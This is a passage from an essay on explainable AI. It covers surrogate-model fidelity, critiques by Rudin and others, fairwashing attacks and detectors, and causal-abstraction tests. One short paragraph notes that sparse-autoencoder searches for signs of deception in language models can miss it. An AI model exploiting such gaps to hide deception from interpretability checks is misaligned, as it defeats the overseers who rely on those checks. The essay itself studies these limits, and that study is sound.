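- ε₊ is the largest share of disagreements that the user will tolerate.

A misleading surrogate is sure to exist if

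L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

The proof adds up disagreement rates. Whenever E disagrees with B₊, either E disagrees with B or B disagrees with B₊, so L(E, B₊) is at most L(E, B) + ε_R. E′ is the best surrogate of B₊, so it disagrees with B₊ no more often than E does, and E₊ is worse than E′ by exactly ε_A. So E₊ disagrees with B₊ on at most a fraction L(E, B) + ε_R + ε_A of cases. Comparing E₊ with B instead of B₊ adds ε_R again, which gives the sum above.

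In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the best readable surrogate disagrees with the black box on 30, so L(E, B) is 0.03. The closest acceptable model disagrees with the black box on 20, so ε_R is 0.02. The best readable surrogate of that acceptable model disagrees with it on 15, and the best readable surrogate that is also acceptable disagrees with it on 25, so ε_A is the difference, 0.01. The sum is 0.03 + 2(0.02) + 0.01 = 0.08. If the user is satisfied with 90% fidelity, ε₊ is 0.10, which is more than 0.08, so some surrogate that never mentions neighbourhood will pass.

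Suppose the user demands 95% agreement instead. The sum of 0.08 is now above the tolerance of 0.05, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a misleading surrogate exists, but in this example one still does. E₊ disagrees with B₊ on 25 applicants, and B₊ disagrees with the black box on 20, so E₊ disagrees with the black box on at most 45 out of 1,000, which is few enough to pass the stricter test.

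A fidelity standard offers real protection only if the other features cannot stand in for the prohibited one. If even the closest acceptable surrogate disagreed with the black box on 150 applicants, a 90% standard would reject every acceptable surrogate. I don't expect this to be common, because lenders and courts hold many correlated facts about each person. In the paper's bail experiment, a surrogate that left out race and gender still had 98.2% fidelity to a black box that used both.

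### Must a surrogate be wrong somewhere?

Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong". She reasons that if a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box anymore. By this argument, anyone who keeps the black box must have a surrogate that is wrong somewhere.

Part of this argument is sound. If a readable surrogate agrees with the black box on every input the lender will ever see, the lender can use the surrogate instead and lose nothing. So if the lender really needs the black box, no surrogate can be both exact and readable. A lender who offers a readable surrogate but insists that the black box is indispensable is conceding that the two differ on some inputs. But perfect surrogates are still possible. A born-again tree matches its forest on every input, although it may be too large to read.

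To count as equal, two models must also give the same output on every possible input. The surrogate that used repayment records had perfect fidelity on the lender's population, yet it was a different model. Replacing the black box with this surrogate would leave every current decision the same but give each one better grounds.

The lender can replace the black box with any readable model that is accurate enough, even one that sometimes disagrees with it. The income rule disagreed with the black box about one applicant in ten and was more accurate. Rudin's practical proposal, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Because this proposal also depends on accuracy, it would stand even if a surrogate could match the black box perfectly.

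Rudin objects that nobody can trust a surrogate with 90% fidelity. This overstates the problem for decisions already made, because the reader can find the mismatches by comparing the two outputs. The income rule approves G, whom the black box refused, so the reader can see that the rule doesn't explain that refusal. The reader can't make this comparison for a hypothetical applicant unless someone runs the black box. But the objection also understates the problem in another way, because the income rule was the wrong explanation even for the nine applicants on whom the two models agreed.

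Uneven fidelity can also badly mislead readers about how the black box treats a small group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and all 100 disagreements fall among them. The surrogate might approve 150 of the 200 while the black box approves only 50, so a reader of the surrogate would put the group's approval rate at 75% when it is actually 25%. For a group with share s of the population, the surrogate's approval rate can be wrong by as much as (1 − fidelity)/s, which here is 0.1/0.2, or 50 percentage points. Critics call it fairwashing when someone picks such a surrogate on purpose.

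Part of Rudin's remedy is to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they show how a model's predictions relate to the features. This seems right for any surrogate whose builder has checked only its outputs. "The lender mostly refuses people who earn under 40,000" accurately summarizes the ten decisions, but it would be false to tell one of the refused applicants that their income was the reason.

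### False understanding in medicine

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar case about medical devices in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They argue that the reason a surrogate gives for a prediction is not necessarily the actual reason, or causally related to it, so surrogates give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better.

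They also expect practical harm. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to justify. A surrogate can confuse the investigation of a mistake because it only approximates the function that produced the decision. If regulators approve only devices that a simple model can approximate well, developers may have to give up accuracy in areas such as image recognition and genetics.

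Babic and colleagues' central argument has a gap. They say that a surrogate's rationales are not necessarily the black box's real reasons, and conclude that those rationales are unlikely to contribute to understanding. That conclusion depends on how often surrogates get the reasons wrong, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

Whether the objection succeeds also depends on what one wants to understand. Babic and colleagues are concerned with the black box's inner workings. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that a surrogate can improve users' functional understanding of a system without replicating its reasoning. They add that it can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. If a high-fidelity surrogate shows a doctor that a model's risk scores rise steeply after age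 70, she gains real knowledge that lets her anticipate many of the model's outputs. Her understanding becomes ersatz when she takes age to be the model's reason. The objection therefore succeeds against surrogates that vendors present as the model's reasoning, but is much weaker against those presented only as summaries of its behaviour.

### Surrogates as idealizations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this kind of criticism the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

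1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. A surrogate does not match the black box's outputs perfectly.
3. If both of these hold, the surrogate probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models also work differently from what they describe and make imperfect predictions. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and quantity as if its molecules never interacted. They do, but this often makes little difference. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, the law gives a pressure of about one atmosphere, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for interactions, gives a figure within half a percent of that. In half a litre, however, the law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals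 equation about 39.

Philosophers call such deliberate distortions *idealizations*. Fleisher argues that they help people understand complex systems by simplifying a model, flagging what makes no difference, and directing attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME's surrogates can do the same. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, it falsely treats the rest of the image as having no influence, but it also draws the user's attention to the face.

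This is a good reply to the third premise. A surrogate can still be useful even if it works differently from the original model and has imperfect fidelity. But the reply doesn't show whether any particular surrogate succeeds. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be relatively rare now, since current methods often give conflicting explanations and adversaries can fool some of them.

The income rule also fails the standard set by the comparison with physics. The gas law ignores something that makes little difference, but it correctly identifies what matters, such as that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. The income rule attributes the decisions entirely to a feature that the black box doesn't have. Fleisher would not defend the rule as a justification for refusing someone. He writes that if a lender tells an applicant her income was too low, income must really have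 driven the decision.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already compared surrogates with scientific models and drawn a less favourable conclusion. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the thing it describes (positive analogies), those known not to match (negative analogies), and those nobody has checked (neutral analogies). For the income rule, these might be:

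- Positive: among the ten applicants, both models refuse everyone who earns under 40,000.
- Negative: the rule uses income, and the black box uses debts and months in the job.
- Neutral: nobody has compared the two on incomes above 75,000.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Engineers use Newtonian physics safely because they know its limits, but a loan applicant who receives a one-line rule doesn't know the limits of that rule. Fleisher thinks Mittelstadt and colleagues underestimate how much a false model can teach, but his own example of the gas law supports their practical demand, since the law is useful to physicists partly because they know when to stop using it.

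### When an idealization becomes deception

Some convenient distortions are harmful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. It therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and its developers later removed the assumption. Because both models contain falsehoods, Sullivan looks for another way to distinguish them.

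Her answer begins with the purpose of the explanation. On the account of idealization she adopts, a model meant to explain a decision may distort only what makes no difference to that decision. She considers two main rules for testing this. Under the *map* rule, the surrogate e must give the same output as the black box b on every input, so e(x) = b(x) for all x. Under the *elimination* rule, the black box's decision must stay the same when any set Y of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant is removed from the full set X, so b(X − Y) = b(X). Either rule can be relaxed to hold with a probability above some threshold.

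The elimination rule rejects the surrogate that matched its black box perfectly on the lender's population. That surrogate ignores neighbourhood, so changing only the neighbourhood score cannot change its decision. The black box approves Applicant M, who scores 0.4 on both features, but refuses M if the neighbourhood score is changed to −0.3.

However, two explanations that contradict each other can both pass the elimination rule. Applicant G's risk score fell below the threshold for refusal only if both the job and the debts changed. An explanation that attributes the refusal only to the new job passes, because G would still be refused after clearing the debts. An explanation that attributes it only to the debts also passes, because G would still be refused after settling into the job. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about a person who will call a creature a spider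 only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is hard to say whether that belief depends on the legs, on the wings or weakly on both, but a linear surrogate must have one set of weights.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and similar methods commonly fail as idealizations of this kind. Her analysis is qualitative, and she knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly. She relies partly on attacks that hid a model's most important feature from LIME. These attacks show that the method can fail, but not how often. She also considers using several imperfect surrogates together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. But this would require a rule for combining them, and several explanations at once may confuse people.

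A surrogate that is acceptable for one purpose may deceive when someone uses it for another. G may want advice on how to get a loan, which requires facts about the world as well as the model, such as whether taking a better-paid job would mean starting again at zero months. A lender could reasonably leave out the main reason for a refusal if the applicant cannot change it, provided the lender presents the letter as advice and not as an explanation of the decision. Sullivan therefore wants user studies to check whether people understand an explanation's purpose and limits. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception, and traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

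### A second thing to trust

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, questions whether trust requires an explanation. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device. Like Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, Shen ties trust to something particular the model should do, and calls this a contract, which specifies the tasks, the population and what counts as success. A lender's contract might be that no more than 5% of approved borrowers default next year. Trust should then follow the probability that the model fulfils the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour.

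Anyone who can run the black box at will can collect that evidence directly. But an explanation creates a second trust problem, because the user must decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. Rudin makes the same point about finding faults, since a surrogate gives engineers two models to troubleshoot.

A calculation supports Shen. Suppose a surrogate has 90% fidelity and is right about 80% of applicants. The black box's accuracy could then be anywhere from 70% to 90%. But finding the 80% figure requires records of who repaid, and those same records could be used to measure the black box's accuracy directly, without the surrogate. If the black box is right about 85% of 500 past applicants, the margin of error is only about three percentage points.

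Shen's conclusion that running the model is sufficient follows almost directly from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges. If trust concerns only measurable behaviour, measuring that behaviour is enough. In practice, this works only if the contract is clear and the test cases resemble future ones. If unemployment doubles, for example, testing the model on last year's applicants may reveal little about how it will perform on next year's. Most applicants also cannot run the lender's model, so they have to trust whoever tested it.

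Shen accepts that understanding how a model works can help when test data are scarce, especially by revealing weaknesses. If an image model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, we can predict that it will fail on pictures without spoons, even before collecting such pictures. Such evidence is a better reason to lower trust in a model than to raise it, since a model that uses sensible features may still perform badly. A surrogate can suggest a weakness, which someone with access to the black box can then test for. Babic and colleagues similarly say that researchers may find surrogates helpful for generating testable hypotheses.

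For most medical devices, Babic and colleagues also prefer evidence of performance and want regulators to emphasize clinical trials over explanations. Doctors already prescribe drugs on this basis, often without knowing the details of the trials. But Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, patients have a strong interest in knowing the grounds for the decision in advance, which a good trial result would not reveal. Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model there from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A surrogate would be inadequate because the hospital would still use the black box to allocate the machines.

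## How faithful surrogates prove to be when measured

Babic and colleagues' objection to surrogates depends on how often surrogates give the wrong reasons for a black box's answers. This is hard to measure because, for most black boxes, nobody knows the right reasons. One test is to change an input and see whether the surrogate's answer changes in the same way as the black box's. If deleting a sentence reverses one model's answer but not the other's, the two models rely on different evidence, even if their original answers matched.

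### Can an open language model explain a closed one?

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta ran this kind of test on language models to see how far an open model such as Llama can explain a closed one such as GPT-4o. An open model is still a black box, even though anyone can inspect its weights. The comparison does, however, test how much one can infer about the reasons for one model's outputs from another model with similar outputs.

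The test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a collection of passages each paired with a yes-or-no question. For each prompt, Chlenski and colleagues recorded each model's log-odds, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). Log-odds of 0 mean the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and log-odds of 2 mean it gives "yes" a probability of about 88%. They then measured two kinds of agreement between models.

- *Prediction fidelity* compares two models' log-odds across all the prompts.
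- *Attribution fidelity* compares how the log-odds change when the researchers delete one sentence. They repeated this for every sentence, which gave 27,516 deletions.

Both measures are r² values, which range from 0 to 1 and give the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other model's numbers can account for.

Suppose two models both have log-odds of 2.0 on a question. Deleting the first sentence of the passage lowers the first model's log-odds to 0.5 and the second model's to 1.9. Deleting the second sentence instead lowers the first model's log-odds to 1.9 and the second model's to 0.5. The models agree exactly on the answer, but each relies on a sentence that the other hardly uses.

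The study covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Over all pairs, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. Neither measurement noise nor chance explains the sentence-level result, since repeating the measurements gave agreement of at least 0.913 and shuffling the changes gave only 0.175.

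However, the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates how much more closely the models' predictions agree than their attributions. If two models have log-odds near +3 whenever the answer is "yes" and near −3 whenever it is "no", their log-odds will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated among the "yes" questions. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median correlations were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among "no" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. So the models mostly agreed on the answer, but their confidence and the importance they assigned to each sentence were only moderately correlated.

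Looking inside the models could be even more misleading. Language models use numbers called attention weights to set how much they draw on each part of the text. The median agreement between open models' attention weights was 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Nearly identical attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two models work alike, because the patterns barely predict which sentences drive the answers.

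Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and matching words was right 63% of the time. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not help.

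These results cover only classification tasks, and the models are no longer the newest. The Claude and GPT-5 families were left out because their interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities. None of the eleven models was trained to imitate another, so the figures don't directly measure the faithfulness of fitted surrogates such as LIME's. But they are evidence against the premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way.

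### High fidelity, lower accuracy

A surrogate can also match most of a black box's behaviour and miss the part that makes the black box accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92, which sounds like a close match. The R² values against the actual costs were:

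| Model | R² against actual costs |
| --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate predicts costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data, without the network. The direction of this result is unsurprising because, on the data used for fitting, the directly fitted model is by definition the most accurate linear model.

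The size of the gap is harder to explain. With exact least-squares fits on one sample, the surrogate's extra error over the directly trained model equals the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The surrogate's R² is 0.11 lower than the directly trained model's, and the network leaves 0.13 of the variance unexplained, so a linear correction would raise the network's R² to 0.98. Training is unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement, so some of the gap probably comes from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

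Decision trees can give the opposite result, as TREPAN's tree did on the heart-disease task. Tree-growing algorithms don't find the best possible tree, so they can benefit from the extra examples that a black box labels, and from labels with less random noise than real outcomes. We therefore can't tell from a surrogate's fidelity whether it will predict better or worse than a model trained without the black box.

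### Fidelity near the case being explained

A local surrogate is supposed to describe the black box near one input, but its builder may measure fidelity over a much wider area. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested how much this matters. The black box was a small neural network that separates two groups of points on a plane. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, then fitted a surrogate for each one to 3,000 random points around it and tested the surrogate on 4,500 others.

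| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogates were least faithful near the points they were meant to explain. This doesn't show in the overall average because few test points were near those points. At the explained points, the surrogates' probabilities were off by about 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 0.50, a surrogate might give 0.31 or 0.69. For a lender, these points would be applicants who only just missed the threshold, many of whom would want an explanation.

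Burger's surrogates gave every sampled point equal weight, whereas LIME gives nearby points more weight to avoid this problem, so the figures do not estimate LIME's error. They are still a reason to ask how faithful a surrogate is near the case it explains, whichever method the builder used.

The random inputs can also be impossible. In a second experiment, Burger generated variations of real people's census records by adding bell-curve noise to five numbers, including capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the generated records violated a physical constraint, usually because the gain or loss was negative. Most of this follows from arithmetic. If someone's gain and loss are both zero, each has a one-half chance of becoming negative, so at least one does three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between the numbers did not help.

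The 73% figure depends heavily on these two features. With LIME's own sampler and six other features from the same data, only 0.2% of the generated people were physically impossible. But a separate check flagged 36% of the generated people as unusual, compared with 10% of real people.

Burger's third experiment used the same black box throughout, a forest of 100 trees, and varied only how the nearby inputs were sampled. It explained predictions for 250 people. The baseline surrogates learned from real records similar to each person's. Shuffling feature values among those records changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of explanations, while just drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. But the surrogates' disagreement with the black box on new people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

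Two surrogates can therefore be equally faithful and give an applicant different main reasons. One letter might give G's debts as the main reason and another her new job, and a fidelity score wouldn't help her choose between them. LIME's default sampler produced a different top feature from the baseline in 90% of cases. Its disagreement with the black box was also more than twice as large, 0.0172 against 0.0064. Burger cautions that the default sampler differs from the baseline in several ways, so the experiment doesn't identify which difference was responsible.

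### Outside familiar data

People often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a network are reliable for this. They trained small language models on strings of brackets, such as "([])", where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The strings had twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The models had to predict the right closing bracket, sometimes long after the opening one.

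Researchers often simplify a network's internal numbers before interpreting them. Friedman and colleagues did this in several ways and compared each simplified model's predictions with the original's. One method compressed the numbers that control attention from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

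This is probably because the compressed numbers kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even depth. That was enough for familiar patterns, but the original model also used finer distinctions to handle new ones. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

Another simplification, which made the network draw only on the bracket with the highest attention weight, erred in the opposite direction. How closely it matched the original depended on the kind of unfamiliar data. It matched well on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A researcher relying on it would have expected the original to handle those deeper strings better than it did.

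Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models that complete computer code. When the models were trained on Java, their simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name used earlier in the program. In one model, simplifying a single component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

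A surrogate can match the black box equally well in a new setting even when the black box is less accurate there. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the richest 10%. Among the richest, however, the network's typical error rose by almost 80%, from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. Someone who monitored only fidelity would have missed this. Among the poorest 10%, fidelity dropped to 0.29, but the network's error barely rose.

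*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, applies the same concern to safety checks. Researchers often replace parts of a model with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent its internal activity as a list of more readable features. The review points out that the replacement may contain mechanisms the original lacks. Researchers who search the replacement for signs of deception and find none have learned only that it contains none they could detect.

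### Fairwashing

So far the builders have tried to make their surrogates faithful. A company that expects a lawsuit may instead look for a surrogate that makes its black box seem fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built an algorithm called LaundryML to show how easily this can be done. It searches for short rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

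*Disagreement* is the share of people on whom the rule list and the black box differ. *Unfairness* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 43% of women, its unfairness is 0.17. Raising β makes the search give more weight to how fair the list looks and less to its fidelity, and λ penalises long lists.

Aïvodji and colleagues used two datasets, one on the incomes of men and women and the other on reoffending among black and white defendants. For each dataset, they tried 12 combinations of β and λ and generated 50 rule lists per combination. From these 600 candidates, they kept the ones that were at most half as unfair as the black box, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

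| Dataset | Black box's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

In the income data, gender was the second most influential feature in the black box and the least influential in the surrogate. The reoffending surrogate is less convincing, since its predictions differed from the black box's for one person in four. An auditor who required 90% fidelity would have rejected it.

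Explaining decisions one at a time made the deception easier. LaundryML searched for a separate rule list for each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data showed clear unfairness. At the highest β, it found a list for every woman that gave the same rejection and had zero unfairness among similar people. Each woman would receive an explanation that seemed fair, and the pattern of unfairness would appear only if someone compared the decisions across many women and men.

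Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four datasets with several kinds of black box and four measures of fairness. Linear surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the black box had a fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit-card default. The credit-card figure means little because those black boxes had an unfairness of only 0.02 or 0.03 on the same measure as above, so there was little unfairness to hide.

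Auditors mostly could not expose such surrogates by testing them on people whose records the company had not seen, because the surrogates did about as well on them. Many also fitted other black boxes trained on the same data. One surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had between 93% and 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. A company could therefore update its black box and keep the old misleading explanation.

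A surrogate can hide about half of an approval gap by changing very few decisions. Suppose the lender above has 500 male and 500 female applicants, so it approves 300 men and 215 women. A surrogate that approves 45 more women but copies every other decision approves 52% of women. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, and fidelity is still 95.5%. A real surrogate must also be short enough to read, which reduces its fidelity somewhat.

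The changed decisions do differ between women and men, however. The surrogate approves 45 (16%) of the 285 women the lender refused, but none of the 200 men it refused. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first fairwashing detector, which is based on such differences. For each group, the detector calculates how often the surrogate approves people the black box approved, and how often it approves people the black box refused. If these rates differ too much between the groups, it reports fairwashing. Its only inputs are the two models' decisions and each person's group.

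Choosing the threshold is difficult because honest surrogates also tend to make a black box look fairer. Suppose the surrogate approves 95% of the people the lender approved and 5% of those it refused, in both groups alike. It then approves 59% of men and 43.7% of women, a gap of 15.3 points instead of the lender's 17. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that whenever these two rates, T and F, are the same in both groups, the surrogate's gap equals the black box's gap multiplied by (T − F), which is less than one unless the surrogate is perfect. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gap even when nobody intends it.

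In experiments, the detector's score rose as the fairwashing became more severe. For decision trees that explained a forest trained on the reoffending data, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the score. The researchers also tested the case of a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. For one black box with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with no gap. A threshold of 0.1 required the surrogate to show a gap of at least 0.107, which still let the company hide half of the unfairness.

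An auditor who has the lender's decisions and knows each applicant's group can also calculate the lender's own gap directly. This is a simpler test of unfairness than checking a surrogate for signs of manipulation, but it works only if the auditor sees the decisions the lender really makes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that platforms can alter their outputs during an audit, and says that designing audits to resist advanced manipulation is an open problem. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) addresses this by comparing a platform's official answers with data collected independently.

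### Training a readable model directly

A lender could avoid these problems by training an interpretable model on its repayment records and using that model to make the decisions, as Rudin recommends. The lender would lose any accuracy that the black box adds.

On tabular data, interpretable and black-box methods often perform almost equally well. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an interpretable method, had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188. Two widely used black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168.

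Sixteen of those datasets were synthetic, and EBM did especially well on them. The published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24. A difference that small would rarely justify using a black box, but it means that EBM's overall lead is not evidence of greater accuracy on real data.

The models called interpretable here also vary widely in how much of them a person can follow. An EBM adds up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. A person can see from the income curve how income affects the score, but could hardly work out a whole prediction by hand. The more compact models in the same comparison were 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points behind the leading three on average. The loss in performance may therefore come mainly from requiring a model short enough to follow in full, which is also what makes many surrogates attractive.

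Other comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, though by a limited margin. *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* compares the best black box on each of 90 datasets with a surrogate of it and with the best directly trained interpretable model. Giving up the black box reduced accuracy slightly on most datasets and greatly on a few. A lender therefore can't tell from an average over many datasets whether its own loss of accuracy would be small or large.

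In *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa tested whether rules extracted from black boxes predict better than a decision tree trained directly. The tree predicted better on three simple datasets (banknotes, irises and types of glass). The best extracted rules were slightly better on cancer and wine data, and considerably better at predicting who survived the Titanic. The extracted rules had an advantage, because the researchers reported only each extraction method's best result across several black boxes. They also used default settings throughout, so a better-tuned tree might have done better on the Titanic data.

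Lenders who want an interpretable model would need to try several. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and methods that search for a formula usually did best at predicting a number. No method was consistently best at choosing between two categories, such as repay or default, and the measurable properties of a dataset didn't help predict which method would do best. Methods that look for very compact models took much longer to train, but for a lender that trains a model a few times a year, an exact explanation is worth some extra computing time.

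These results support Rudin's proposal, at least for the kind of data that lenders and courts mostly use. Comparing a black box with good interpretable models on the actual task is also easier than proving that a surrogate's explanations are correct. The results are much less useful for images and free text, which have few meaningful features that a short list of rules could use.

Replacing the black box is also an option only for those who control it, which journalists and refused applicants do not.

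## Testing whether a network runs the proposed algorithm

Swapping activity between two runs, as in the earlier example of applicants J and A, can test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes the swap as the last of three stages in a method called *causal abstraction*. In the first two stages, the researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, then searches the network for places that might store the algorithm's intermediate values.

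### Adding three numbers

Their example is a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add x and y first, then add z to the result. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher guesses that a certain group of neurons stores x + y, and takes these steps:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of the chosen neurons. If the guess is right, this activity represents 4 + 5 = 9.
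3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the activity of those neurons with the recording.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts. The algorithm now adds 9 to 3, so the network should output 12.

If the output stays at 6, the neurons made no difference. But an output of 12 doesn't prove that they store x + y. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so the swap would also give 12 if the neurons stored x + z or y + z. Taking the recording from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish between these possibilities.

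| What the neurons store | Output with the value from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the value from (4, 6, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A full test therefore covers every pair of inputs. Here, 1,000 inputs make a million ordered pairs, which a computer can easily test. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample and report the share of swaps that succeed, called *swap accuracy*. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees for claims based on such samples.

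A simpler approach is to train a small model, called a *probe*, to read x + y from the network's activity. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared probes with swaps on a version of the language model BERT that judges how two sentences are logically related. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases almost everywhere the researchers looked, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few places.

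The swap tests on BERT were a partial success. The researchers took 1,000 examples and, for each step of a proposed logical algorithm, looked for the largest group within which every swap worked. For most steps, this group contained a sizeable share of the examples but not all of them. The groups were much smaller for a network that got only 46% of the test questions right, compared with BERT's 88%.

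### Which algorithm does Alpaca run?

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this method to a large general-purpose language model. The model, Alpaca, has 7 billion parameters and is small and old by current standards. The researchers gave it a lower limit, an upper limit and an amount of money, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount was between them. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

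They proposed four algorithms, each of which always gives the right answer. Comparing outputs could not have shown which one Alpaca was using.

| Algorithm | What it works out first | Swap accuracy | Rough baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
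| Mid-point distance | The point halfway between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

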